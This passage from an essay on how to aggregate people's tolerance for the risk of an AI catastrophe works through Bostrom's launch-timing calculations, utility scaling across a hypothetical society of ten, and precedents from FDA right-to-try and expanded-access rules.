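Carl's 97% assumes that a year in the distant future is worth as much to him as next year. Suppose instead that he discounts the future at a yearly rate ρ. With a constant annual risk of dying m, his remaining life is then worth 1/(m + ρ) undiscounted years, and his threshold becomes

x = 1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ) = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ),

where m₀ is 2.5% under a pause and m₁ is about 0.07% after a successful launch. At a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom calls medium, 40 years count as 18.2 and 1,400 years count as 32.6. The threshold falls to 44%. Bostrom's low rate of 1.5% gives 61% and his high rate of 5% gives 32%. Even a rate of 0.2% is enough to bring it down to 90%.

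These rates matter much less when Bostrom uses them to work out how long to delay a launch. When a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, discounting at 3% lengthens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the wait depends mostly on how fast the risk is falling. Discounting can even shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person wants the better years sooner. For the choice between launching now and never, discounting always lowers the threshold, but not below a minimum that depends on how much better life would be after a launch. If each year were twice as good, that minimum would be 50%.

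Bostrom also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as a life gets longer. He raises the total number of years to the power 1 − γ, where γ now describes curvature in years of life instead of consumption and has a medium value of 0.26. If years are undiscounted, a life 35 times as long is worth 35^0.74, or about 13.9, times as much, so the threshold is still 93%. The threshold is the same whether we apply the curve to expected years or to each possible lifespan, as long as the annual risk of dying is constant.

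Bostrom applies the curve to discounted years. At a 3% discount rate, the longer life is worth only 1.8 times as much as the shorter one, and the curve reduces this to 1.54, which gives a threshold of 35%.

The next table shows what each change in Carl's preferences would do to the society of ten if the other nine kept their thresholds.

| Carl's preferences | Carl's threshold | Social threshold, present-life scale | Social threshold, range normalization |
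|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 77.1% | 19.9% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 93% | 58.8% | 19.5% |
| 1.5% discounting | 61% | 22.8% | 16.3% |
| Success worth at most twice his present life | 50% | 19.4% | 15.2% |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 18.0% | 14.6% |
| 3% discounting and curvature of 0.26 | 35% | 16.3% | 13.7% |

The fourth row caps the value of any life. If success is worth at most B times a person's present life, their threshold can't exceed 1 − 1/B. If Chappell's "minor bonus" meant that extra centuries add a quarter to the value of a life, B would be 1.25 and the threshold would be at most 20%.

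Bostrom describes a stricter limit, which he calls the "full cup" view and rejects. On this view, about 70 years make a full life and living much longer adds little, so only the next 40 years would matter to a 30-year-old. The threshold would still be above zero because many people die before 70. At a constant 2.5% annual risk of dying, a person can expect to live through about 25 of the next 40 years, compared with 39 after a successful launch. This gives a threshold of 36%. Real 30-year-olds have a much lower risk of dying, so their threshold would be lower.

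All of these calculations describe what Carl might want. If he doesn't discount the future, a planner who discounts it for him replaces his preferences with somebody else's. In a society of ten Carls, a planner who applied the 3% rate would refuse a launch at a 50% risk even though all ten wanted it.

### What people's choices reveal about very long lives

Bostrom takes his values for curvature from health economics, where researchers estimate how people trade off different lengths of life. He cites Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005) and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006), and reports that exponents typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85, which corresponds to a γ between 0.15 and 0.35. Power curves like the one above usually fit better than exponential curves, which level off at a ceiling.

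The two curves differ little for ordinary lifespans but a lot for Carl's. Suppose an exponential curve bends as much at 40 years as the power curve with a γ of 0.26. For an extension from 40 years to 80, the power curve gives a threshold of 40% and the exponential curve gives 44%. For an extension from 40 years to 1,400, the power curve gives 93% and the exponential curve gives 77%. On the present-life scale, Carl's weight would be 13.9 with the power curve and 4.4 with the exponential curve. Estimates from ordinary lifespans therefore aren't enough to determine how much weight a planner should give Carl.

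Bostrom also cites some evidence against the full cup view, a 1998 study by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time, and patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. Bostrom thinks the full cup view gets much of its appeal from the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which a successful launch might remove. The study supports him on the value of another year at 80, but it provides little evidence about how people would value more time after living for centuries.

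Asking people whether they would like to live to 120 would not fill this gap. Someone who says yes might accept a 1% risk of death for it or a 90% risk, and the planner needs to know which. A "no" is more informative, because a person who would turn down the extra years even without any risk has no reason to accept a risk for them, though they might still accept some risk for a better life of normal length. The answer could also depend on whether the person imagines being in good health during those years and whether their friends and family would live as long, so a useful survey would have to specify both and then vary the risk.

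### As the threshold approaches 100%

Suppose Carl still values every year equally, but a successful launch would give him far more than 1,400 years. The next table again leaves the other nine people's thresholds unchanged.

| Carl's lifespan after success | Carl's threshold | Social threshold, present-life scale | Social threshold, range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 77.1% | 19.9% |
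| 4,000 years | 99% | 90.9% | 20.1% |
| 40,000 years | 99.9% | 99.0% | 20.2% |
| 400,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 20.2% |

As Carl's threshold approaches 100%, his weight on the present-life scale grows without limit, and the social threshold also approaches 100%, however cautious the others are. A larger population reduces his influence only slowly. If his threshold were 99.9%, it would take more than a thousand people like Bob to bring the social threshold down to 50%.

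Under range normalization, Carl's weight stays at one tenth. Even if his threshold rose from 0 to 100%, the social threshold would rise by only ten percentage points, from 10.2% to 20.2%.

Carl accepts a launch at every risk up to 97%, whether he expects 1,400 years or 40,000. His choices differ only when death is almost certain, but this very small change raises the figure on the present-life scale from 77% to 99%. People have little practice in making such choices, so the present-life scale depends most on the part of Carl's preferences that is hardest to know.

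### When most people would gain centuries

Nozick's example usually involves one monster against everyone else. Chappell thinks its distinctive objection is that letting one individual's interests trump everyone else's seems absurd. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for apparently conflating this with the different case where a large group outweighs a smaller one. The distinction matters for AI because a successful launch could give nearly everyone centuries of life.

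If the three moderate people came to share Carl's preferences, the social threshold would rise to 93% on the present-life scale and 40% under range normalization. If all ten shared them, it would be 97% on every scale. Nobody would then be sacrificed for a monster, because each person would accept the gamble for their own benefit.

Suppose that six people have Carl's threshold and four have Bob's. Range normalization gives a social threshold of 59%, and the four cautious people can complain that the majority is gambling with their lives. This is a serious objection to majorities imposing risks on minorities, but range normalization still gives everyone equal weight. The equal-gain scale gives a social threshold of 4.9%, with 97% of the weight on the four cautious people. The six who would gamble for centuries of life could then say that the cautious people are the monsters.

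Bob would also gain 1,400 years from a successful launch, but he doesn't want them as much as Carl does and won't accept more than a 2% risk. A planner who counted years instead of preferences, as seemed reasonable for Hugo and Ida, would assign all ten people a threshold of 97%. That would remove any inequality between Carl and Bob, but only by assuming that Bob wants the extra years as much as Carl does.

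### Full weight or a cap

The case for giving Carl full weight is that his gain would be real and he would otherwise die. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and notes that about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Carl would live 1,360 fewer years under a pause than after a successful launch. A planner who caps his influence ignores most of that loss.

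Anyone who takes this position has to explain why most people would refuse to bet their remaining years on a coin flip. The most plausible explanation is that most people value each additional year less than the one before, or value later years less than earlier ones, but then there are probably few people like Carl. Anyone who takes this position also has to explain why Bob should have to accept a risk because of Carl's preferences. Carl's gamble would put nine other lives at risk as well as his own, whereas a surgical patient consents to a risk to their own life.

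The case for a cap is that one person's valuation of a life nobody has ever lived should not determine whether everyone else survives. But a rule that gives every person the same utility range gives no extra weight to a "negative utility monster", someone whose worst outcome is centuries of agony, which seems wrong. Defenders of a cap could limit only claims to very large gains and leave claims to relief from suffering uncapped, but they would need a separate way to tell the two apart, because vNM utilities have no natural zero.

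A planner also has to decide what to cap. One option is to cap the value of success to any one person at, say, five present lives. Carl then counts as having a threshold of 80%, and the society's threshold on the present-life scale falls from 77% to 35%. But a society of ten Carls would unanimously accept a launch at 90% risk, and this planner would refuse it.

The planner could instead shrink all of Carl's utilities until his weight is 5. He keeps his threshold of 97%, the planner never overrides a unanimous choice, and the society's threshold is 41%. But his present life counts for only 0.15, while everyone else's counts for 1. No cap can avoid both problems, because a planner who respects Carl's own threshold and counts his present life equally has to give him a weight of 33.

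Capping the weight is probably better for deciding whether to launch AI, because it leaves each person's own judgement about the risk intact. If Carl and Bob were both drowning, the planner could use a separate rule for rescues that counts their lives equally. But the planner could then no longer rank every decision by the same sum.

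## What drug rules for the terminally ill show

Drug regulators have dealt with people like Carl for decades. A patient with months to live may want a drug that could kill them sooner, even if a healthy person would think the risk reckless. Bostrom's comparison of a launch with risky heart surgery relies on the intuition that such a patient should be free to take the risk. American law mostly allows this, but with conditions, several of which protect people other than the patient.

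### Access before approval

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must test it on people in three phases and convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly checks whether the drug is safe enough for further testing. Phase II involves up to several hundred people and phase III up to several thousand. In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit cited the plaintiffs' estimate that testing an average drug takes nearly seven years.

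Patients who can't wait may get an unapproved drug outside a trial through the FDA's expanded access program. The rules in force in 2007 covered serious or immediately life-threatening diseases with no satisfactory alternative treatment. The drug had to be in a controlled trial, and its maker had to be actively seeking approval. Even if a patient was willing to take the risk, the FDA could refuse access if it saw no reasonable basis for thinking the drug worked, or if the drug would add an unreasonable and significant risk.

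In practice the FDA rarely refuses. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that it approved 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, or 99%. Drug companies are a bigger obstacle, because they don't have to supply the drug. If the company turns a patient down, there is no drug to ask the FDA for, so the 99% doesn't measure the share of patients who get the drug they want.

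### The Abigail Alliance case

Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001 without the experimental drug she had sought, which the FDA approved years later, according to The Washington Times (2007). Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which asked the FDA to let companies sell some drugs to terminally ill patients after phase I trials. The Alliance argued that further tests protect patients who have other options but can take longer than a dying patient has left to live. The FDA answered that the proposal would give almost total weight to early availability and neglect the need to know what a drug does. The Alliance then sued, claiming a constitutional right.

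A D.C. Circuit panel (2006) sided with the patients by two votes to one, but the full court overturned that ruling a year later by eight votes to two. According to SCOTUSblog, the judges split over what right the Alliance was claiming. The majority understood it as a right to take experimental drugs that nobody had yet found to be safe, while the dissenters understood it as a right to save one's own life.

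The Alliance pointed out that Congress had not required proof of effectiveness until 1962. It also argued that the common law lets people in mortal danger defend themselves, even at great risk, and penalizes anyone who stops a rescue. The majority replied that American governments had regulated the safety of drugs since colonial times, and that a drug that has only completed phase I has not yet been proved safe. It added that the common law protects only reasonable force in self-defence and necessary aid in a rescue, and that nobody can say in advance that an unproven drug is reasonable or necessary. Only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials are approved.

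Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver speeding towards a cliff needs to brake, even if braking might not stop the car in time. Rogers wanted the FDA to prove that it had a compelling reason to stop the patients, but she did not think they should win automatically.

A terminally ill patient could reasonably want a drug that will probably fail. A patient with six months to live who values every month equally would break even on a drug with a 5% chance of giving ten more years, even if it killed at once whenever it failed. Actual odds would usually be worse, since even an approved drug often helps only some of the people who take it.

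The court held that there is no fundamental right to experimental drugs. The government therefore needed only a rational basis for its policy, and protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs was one. The majority left Congress and the FDA free to strike a different balance.

### Right to try

Congress passed the Right to Try Act in 2018, after 40 states had passed related laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018). The Act lets patients take an experimental drug without the FDA's permission if they have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial. The drug must have completed phase I. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* adds that its maker must still be developing it and that the FDA must not have put its trials on hold.

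Patients have hardly used the Act. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs used under it from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Companies must tell the FDA how many patients they treated, as FDA's *Right to Try* explains, but the FDA publishes only the number of drugs. President Trump has claimed that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House offered no evidence when FactCheck.org asked for it. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try.

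One reason is that companies and doctors often want the FDA involved. It has confidential safety data from other trials and can require changes to a treatment plan before a patient gets hurt. A company that hopes to sell its drug also has little to gain from avoiding the agency that must approve it.

Reason's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (2026) is an opinion piece prompted by the FDA's refusal in April 2026 to approve RP1, a melanoma treatment. It objects to regulators deciding how much risk to tolerate on patients' behalf, but it also holds that companies, doctors and hospitals must stay free to refuse. In its view, a dying patient may take a risk with anyone willing to help but can't require others to help.

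Legislators have since tried to make more patients eligible. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal bill on treatments tailored to one person. The bill would also cover diseases that are severely debilitating but not fatal. Montana dropped the terminal illness requirement from its law in 2023, and in 2025 it created licences for clinics that offer drugs that have passed only phase I trials. These changes are hard to defend if closeness to death justified the exception. They make more sense on the view that adults may take whatever risks they like with their own bodies.

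### Weaker evidence for deadlier diseases

Regulators can also help dying patients by approving drugs for them on weaker evidence. Researchers can wrongly conclude from a trial that a useless treatment works, or they can miss one that does work. *Null results in clinical trials* calls these Type I and Type II errors, respectively. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) gives 2.5% as the usual limit on the chance of a Type I error in a one-sided test.

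The economist Andrew Lo and several co-authors, among them Vahid Montazerhodjat, Leah Isakov and Shomesh Chaudhuri, would choose this limit by comparing the harm each error does. In its simplest form, the method minimizes

p·α·A + (1 − p)·β·R,

where p is the probability that the drug is useless, α and β are the rates of the two errors, A is the harm of approving a useless drug and R is the harm of rejecting a good one. For a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β, because stricter evidence also keeps out more good drugs.

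The next table is an illustration that assumes that half of all tested drugs are useless and that the trial is large enough to detect 90% of good drugs when α is 2.5%.

| Harm of approving a useless drug, relative to rejecting a good one | Best false-positive rate (α) | Good drugs rejected (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as great | 1.0% | 18% |
| Three times as great | 2.5% | 10% |
| Equal | 5.3% | 5.3% |
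| One tenth as great | 18% | 1.0% |

Under these assumptions, a regulator who insists on 2.5% treats approving a useless drug as three times as bad as rejecting a good one. That ratio may be right for a mild illness with decent treatments, but it is hard to believe for a disease that kills most patients within a year.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used US data on the burden of disease to estimate the harms and calculate the best rates for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual limit was too lax. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) likewise lists disease severity and existing treatments among the factors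 that could justify different limits for different trials.

The 27.8% is the chance of approving a drug if that drug does nothing. It can't be compared with Ann's 30% because it isn't a risk of death. Patients who take an ineffective drug lose money, suffer side effects and perhaps miss a better treatment, but most of them would have died of the disease anyway.

Weighing harms to patients also leaves out how companies respond. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) warns that a loose standard may attract trials of unpromising drugs, and proposes limiting the chance of approving a useless drug to about C/4R, where C is the cost of the trial to the company and R now stands for its revenue if the drug wins approval. A trial pays only if the chance of approval is at least C/R, so under this limit no more than a quarter of approved drugs should be useless. A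 $50 million trial of a drug that would earn $1 billion would face a limit of 1.25%. This can conflict with Lo's approach, because a drug for a deadly disease may be very profitable and so face a stricter limit.

The FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials in 2026. Bayesian methods combine a trial's results with what researchers believed beforehand. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) stresses that the flexibility of these methods requires a higher standard of advance planning. Using them doesn't by itself make approval easier. If researchers start with no prior information and approve a drug once they are 97.5% sure that it works, the false-positive rate is still about 2.5%. Lo's higher false-positive rates come from the harms he and his co-authors put into the calculation.

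### Asking patients what they would accept

Researchers can estimate the harms in Lo's formula from patients' choices instead of disease statistics. In an FDA-sponsored survey published in 2015, Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues asked 540 American adults with obesity to choose repeatedly between hypothetical weight-loss devices. The devices differed in features such as how much weight a person would lose, for how long, and the risk of dying. The researchers used these choices to calculate the highest risk of death that people would accept for a given weight loss. This is an individual threshold of the same kind as x_i, except that success means losing weight. A risk-tolerant respondent would accept a 0.01% risk of death to lose about 10% of body weight for five years.

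In January 2015 the FDA approved an implanted device that had missed one of its weight-loss targets, citing the survey as evidence that some patients would accept the device's risks for its benefit. It was enough that a group of informed people would choose the device, even if the average patient would not, because cautious patients lose nothing when a device they dislike goes on sale.

Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues later used the same survey to set error rates for trials of weight-loss devices. They found that the best rate was above 5% for low-risk devices that might work well and below 5% for riskier ones that might help less. The planner still has to average patients' preferences when they disagree, because one trial can have only one standard of proof.

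### When the risk can spread

Transplants from animals are closer to the AI case because they can endanger people other than the patient. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland gave David Bennett, who was dying of heart failure, the heart of a genetically modified pig. The FDA had allowed the operation under expanded access. Bennett lived for two months, and doctors found signs of a pig virus that had come with the heart.

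There is no sign that Bennett infected anyone, but the possibility worries regulators because an animal virus could adapt to a human host and then spread. The US Public Health Service's 2001 guidelines therefore call for monitoring recipients for life. Under these guidelines, recipients should never donate blood or tissue and should tell the people closest to them about the risk of infection. Researchers should screen the source animals and keep samples for 50 years so that they can trace a later outbreak. The recipients' duties conflict with the usual freedom to leave a medical study at any time, because the risk to others continues even if a patient with a pig's heart stops coming to appointments.

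None of these safeguards depends on how badly the patient wants the transplant, whereas a sum of utilities would. Suppose that a pig's organ could give Carl the long life he hopes for from AI, but might start an epidemic that kills all ten people. The other nine would gain nothing from the transplant. On the present-life scale, the sum would favour the operation at any risk of an epidemic below 76%. The limit would be 11% under range normalization and 0.3% on the equal-gain scale. A regulator would be very unlikely to accept either of the first two figures, or even to base a limit on Carl's enthusiasm at all.

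Unlike Carl's transplant, an AI launch would also benefit Bob. He accepts a 2% risk from a launch but has no reason of his own to accept any risk from the transplant. The rules on animal organs are therefore too strict a model for AI in this respect. They are also too lenient in another, because lifelong monitoring works only if doctors have time to notice an infection and contain it, and an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to respond.

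### What later patients lose

Early access can also harm people other than the patient who gets the drug. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a history of trial design, notes that the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, distinguishes research from treatment. Research aims at knowledge that will help a larger group of patients. In many trials, half of the volunteers get the standard treatment or a placebo, so people have less reason to enroll if they can get the new drug elsewhere.

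Wide access to bone marrow transplants for breast cancer delayed evidence that would have spared later patients the procedure. *False Hope* (Rettig, Jacobson and colleagues, 2007) describes how tens of thousands of American women had high-dose chemotherapy followed by a transplant, mostly outside trials, while the trials that could have tested the treatment struggled to recruit. Those trials eventually found it no better than ordinary chemotherapy, so many women had gone through a gruelling and sometimes fatal procedure for no added benefit.

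Some of the access rules guard against this. The 2007 rules required a controlled trial to be under way, and Right to Try excludes patients who could join one. But the Right to Try Act limits how the FDA can use the outcomes of patients who use it, and the agency reports that for all 21 drugs, those outcomes played no part in reviewing an application. Twenty-one drugs in more than six years are probably too few to have slowed many trials. If many patients took this route, however, later patients would have less evidence about the drugs.

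Launching AI early could cause a similar loss if it meant giving up safety research that would have made a later launch less dangerous. Everyone who would rather have waited would be worse off, and so would Carl himself if he would have lived to see the safer launch.

### Consent, waiting and delay

If each person could decide separately whether to gamble on AI, as patients can with a drug, Carl and the three moderates would accept a 20% risk and the other six would decline it. Nobody would then need to compare their utilities. Pancreatic and prostate cancer drugs can likewise have separate error rates because approving a drug for one disease doesn't force it on patients with the other. A launch would expose all ten people to the same risk, six of them against their will.

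The drug rules also require that a patient has no other options left. Hugo, with a month to live, meets that condition, but Carl, with 40 years left, meets it only if a launch is the only thing that can ever give him a longer life and waiting would not make the launch safer. A launch also has no equivalent of a phase I trial. Developers can test an AI system for many dangers beforehand, but they cannot start by exposing only a few dozen volunteers to the risk that it kills everyone.

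The idea that a person's alternatives affect which risks are reasonable does carry over. Both the FDA's exceptions and Lo's error rates reflect the view that a gamble that would be foolish for a healthy person can be sensible for a dying one. A planner who dismissed Carl's 97% as a mistake just because Bob would never accept it would be ignoring this. The precedent supports counting Carl's preference, but not letting it outweigh the refusal of nine other people.

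The best reply on behalf of the dying is that they did not consent to waiting. Reason calls delay "not a neutral outcome" for them. When regulators hold back a drug that works, people die waiting for it, just as people die from a bad drug, although those who die waiting are harder to identify. If a pause prevents Hugo from getting a treatment that would have saved him, he dies because of other people's caution. Neither a launch nor a pause has everyone's consent, so lack of consent alone can't be a reason to choose the pause.

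This reply seems right as far as it goes, so deaths during a delay belong in the calculation. Many people would still distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them, and would want stronger reasons for a launch that kills Bob than for a pause in which Hugo dies of old age. But even a planner who rejects that distinction doesn't have to launch at once. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, even if a successful launch would have prevented every death. For a planner who counts only the lives of people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

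## Whether wishes about other people's lives should count

Bob's 2% threshold is hard to explain if he thinks only of himself, because a successful launch would give him a much longer life. He may refuse a higher risk because a catastrophe would also kill his grandchildren and prevent anyone from being born after them. A planner who adds up preferences has to decide whether to count wishes about other people's lives.

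Philosophers came to this problem by considering prejudiced wishes. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find the presence of a small minority very disagreeable. As Chang (2000) recounts, adding up everyone's satisfaction could favour removing the minority. Several writers responded by filtering out some preferences before adding up the rest.

### Three filters

Harsanyi would filter preferences in two steps. He would first replace preferences based on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion with what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. He would then exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if people would still hold them after reflection. He argues that utilitarian duties are based on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt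 someone else out of spite.

Carl passes the second test easily. He wishes nobody harm and would be glad if the other nine lived for 1,400 years too. The danger to them is a side effect of his wish for a longer life. Harsanyi's filter would exclude the preferences of a dying man who wants a launch because he can't bear to be outlived, and of someone who wants a pause only to stop the rich from living longer. Such motives probably explain few people's thresholds. The first test is less predictable, since a planner could use it to dismiss Carl's 97% as thoughtless or Bob's 2% as panic.

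Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He argued that a utilitarian should count only the personal ones. In an example adapted from BLTC Research, the sum would include Ann's and Bob's wishes to be rich, but not Ann's wish that Bob be poor. Dworkin said that including such a wish would be a form of double counting, because Bob's chances would then depend on how much other people like or respect him as well as on what they want for themselves.

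This reasoning applies to affection as well as hatred, so Dworkin's filter removes Bob's concern for his grandchildren but keeps Carl's wish for himself. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for family and friends. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had come to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that leaving out someone's external preferences could equally be called undercounting that person. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, but he finds a better argument in Dworkin's later work. A utilitarian planner is trying to work out what society should do, so a citizen's moral theory is a rival answer to that question. If Bob's 2% means that no society should ever gamble with humanity's future at worse odds, a planner who counts it becomes, in Chang's phrase, "a political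 pollster". That seems a good reason to leave out opinions about the right social threshold. Bob's love for his grandchildren isn't a moral theory, but Chang would exclude it too, because it favours some people over others.

Neither Hart's objection nor Chang's argument deals with people who don't exist yet. The planner can include the preferences of Bob's living grandchildren in the sum, so including his concern for them as well arguably counts them twice. But the sum doesn't include the preferences of people who might be born next century, so if the planner ignores Bob's concern for them, nothing in the calculation represents them.

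Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences is also hard to apply. Dora prefers a pause even to a safe success because she dislikes the idea of a world run by machines. Her preference is personal if she would hate living in such a world and external if she disapproves of other people living in it. She may be unable to tell which it is. Chang notes that Dworkin never defines the "goods" that personal preferences are about, and that under a broad enough definition every external preference would count as personal.

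Under the third filter, people do much of the filtering themselves. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that utilitarians have been too quick to grant people rights as protection against others' perverse wishes, when they could first look more closely at the wishes. He thinks each person has several sets of preferences and applies different ones in different settings. Citizens who make a decision together tend to voice their public-spirited preferences and suppress their selfish ones. For example, a forty-year-old American in the mid-twentieth century had reason to discount the future by about 0.4% a year because he might not live to see it. That reason no longer applied when he voted on a public project, and people do vote for projects that will bring benefits long after their deaths.

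Laundering of this kind would keep Bob's concern for future generations, which Dworkin's filter removes. Carl's position would be harder to defend, because he can't easily tell a public meeting that everyone should face a 97% risk so that he can live longer. If he supported a risk of no more than 50% as a citizen, the social threshold under range normalization would fall from 19.9% to 15.2%. But he could argue that everybody deserves a longer life, which is a public-spirited reason for a launch. Anyone who surveys people about AI risk therefore has to decide whether to ask what they want for themselves or what they would support as citizens.

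### What filtering does to the social threshold

Suppose the six cautious people would accept a 20% risk if they thought only of themselves, and that concern for others lowers this to 2%. The other four care only about their own lives. Under range normalization, a planner who ignores external preferences gets

x* = (6 × 20% + 3 × 30% + 97%) / 10 = 30.7%.

The filter's effect depends on the scale.

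| Scale | All preferences | Self-interest only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-gain | 3.2% | 24.4% |
| Range normalization | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Present-life | 77.1% | 77.8% |

On the equal-gain scale, the filter removes most of the extra weight that comes from extreme caution. On the present-life scale, the filter changes little, because Carl has most of the weight with or without it.

In the same example, whether concern for others gives a person extra influence depends on how the planner scales utilities. Suppose that on self-interest alone, Bob's utilities are 0 for catastrophe, 80 for the pause and 100 for success, so he would accept a risk of up to 20%. His concern for others cuts that limit to 2% if it lowers his utility for catastrophe to −900, since 20/1,000 is 2%. If the planner fixes the scale on people's own stakes and adds their concern for others afterwards, the weights of Bob and the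 other five cautious people grow tenfold, and the social threshold drops to 4.8%. Dworkin's complaint fits this case well. Under range normalization, Bob's weight stays at 1 however many people he cares about, and his concern for them takes up nine tenths of it. Range normalization therefore removes much of the reason for the filter.

A serious drawback of filtering is that it can override everybody. Ten people with Bob's preferences would all refuse a launch at a 10% risk, but a planner who counted only their self-interest would go ahead. Chang argues that principles of fairness can be set aside when people are unanimous and applied only when preferences conflict. This would protect the ten Bobs. If Carl replaced one of them, however, the filter would apply and the social threshold would jump from 2% to 27.7%. Without any filter, it would rise to 11.5%.

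### Limiting what a preference can justify

A planner can count everyone's preferences in full and still hold that some things must not be done to people to satisfy those preferences. Bob might have a right not to have a deadly risk imposed on him, however much Carl would gain.

If that right is strict, a launch needs everyone's acceptance, so the acceptable risk is the lowest threshold anyone holds. In the society of ten, that is 2%, and if Dora joins, nobody may launch even a perfectly safe AI. The usual objection is that a strict right would forbid ordinary activities such as driving, since every car journey carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk.

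One way to save the right is to apply it only to risks above a certain threshold, but small risks add up. If each of 100 AI projects carries an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is about 9.5%. The planner would also have to choose the threshold, and adding up preferences was meant to help with that choice.

Another way is to allow a risk if everyone exposed to it gains from the practice as a whole. This explains why driving is acceptable, since pedestrians benefit from deliveries and ambulances, and most of them sometimes drive. For AI, the answer depends on how gains are measured. Using their own preferences, all ten people gain from a launch only if the risk is below 2%, but using Bostrom's estimates of life expectancy, they all gain at any risk below 97%. Courts can also compensate the victims of a car accident, which is impossible after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

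How a harm comes about may also matter. According to *Dignified Morality*, Dworkin distinguished deliberate harm from unintended harm and harm caused by competition. He held that morality forbids deliberately harming people by using or taking their bodies or property without their consent. A developer who launched an AI that then killed everyone would have caused unintended harm, unless exposing people to the risk counts as using them.

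Contractualists such as T.M. Scanlon allow an act only if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. This wouldn't protect Bob any better if objections were measured on the 0-to-1 scale. At a 20% risk, Bob would lose 0.18 from a launch and Carl would lose 0.77 from a pause, so Carl would have the stronger objection. If society followed the strongest single objection, it would launch at any risk up to 49.5%, because six cautious people would count for no more than one.

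Scanlon's own version avoids this result because it is based on the reasons anyone would have in a given position, not on how intensely a particular person feels, so Carl's enthusiasm gives him no advantage. Contractualists still have to decide whether to compare people's chances beforehand or what finally happens to them. If they compare chances measured in years of life, they get Bostrom's 97% again. If they compare final results and ignore how unlikely those were, a pedestrian's death outweighs any driver's convenience, and they again have to forbid driving.

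### Deaths during a pause

A right against imposed risk seems to favour the pause, but people also die while they wait for AI. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that a factory that gives people cancer harms them, but an agency that refuses to fund research into a cure does not. A supporter of faster development replied that a government that enforces a pause is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. The first commenter agreed that stopping the surgeon harms the patient, but denied that forcing a scientist to retire harms the people whom later discoveries would have saved. On this view, the disease kills those people, and they had no right to the benefits of the scientist's work.

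The surgeon example correctly shows that an enforced pause is more than a failure to help, but it leaves out the danger to everyone else. Police who stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd haven't killed the patient inside, even if the delay is fatal. Launching an AI system that endangers people who refuse the risk is more like driving the ambulance through the crowd than performing the operation.

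Even so, the difference between killing and letting die would have to be enormous to justify Bob's 2% on its own. Suppose a planner treats each year of life that a catastrophe takes away as k times as bad as a year that a pause prevents people from gaining. With Bostrom's lifespans, a launch is then acceptable if

1,360·(1 − x) > 40·k·x, or x < 1,360 / (1,360 + 40k).

The limit is 97% if k is 1, 77% if k is 10, and 25% if k is 100. It falls to 2% only if k is almost 1,700. Someone who defends 2% on this ground therefore probably believes that no number of extra years of life can make up for a killing, or doubts that AI would deliver those years.

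A more moderate view of killing can still support waiting for a safer launch. If a planner counts a death in a catastrophe the same as a death during the delay, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the planner regards a death in a catastrophe as ten times as bad, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough.

### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

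Bostrom's 2026 paper has much the same effect as Dworkin's filter, because its calculations include only what living people stand to gain or lose themselves. Bostrom suggests that if people also cared about one another, old people's concern for their grandchildren would favour a later launch and young people's concern for their parents would favour an earlier one, so the net effect could be "roughly a wash".

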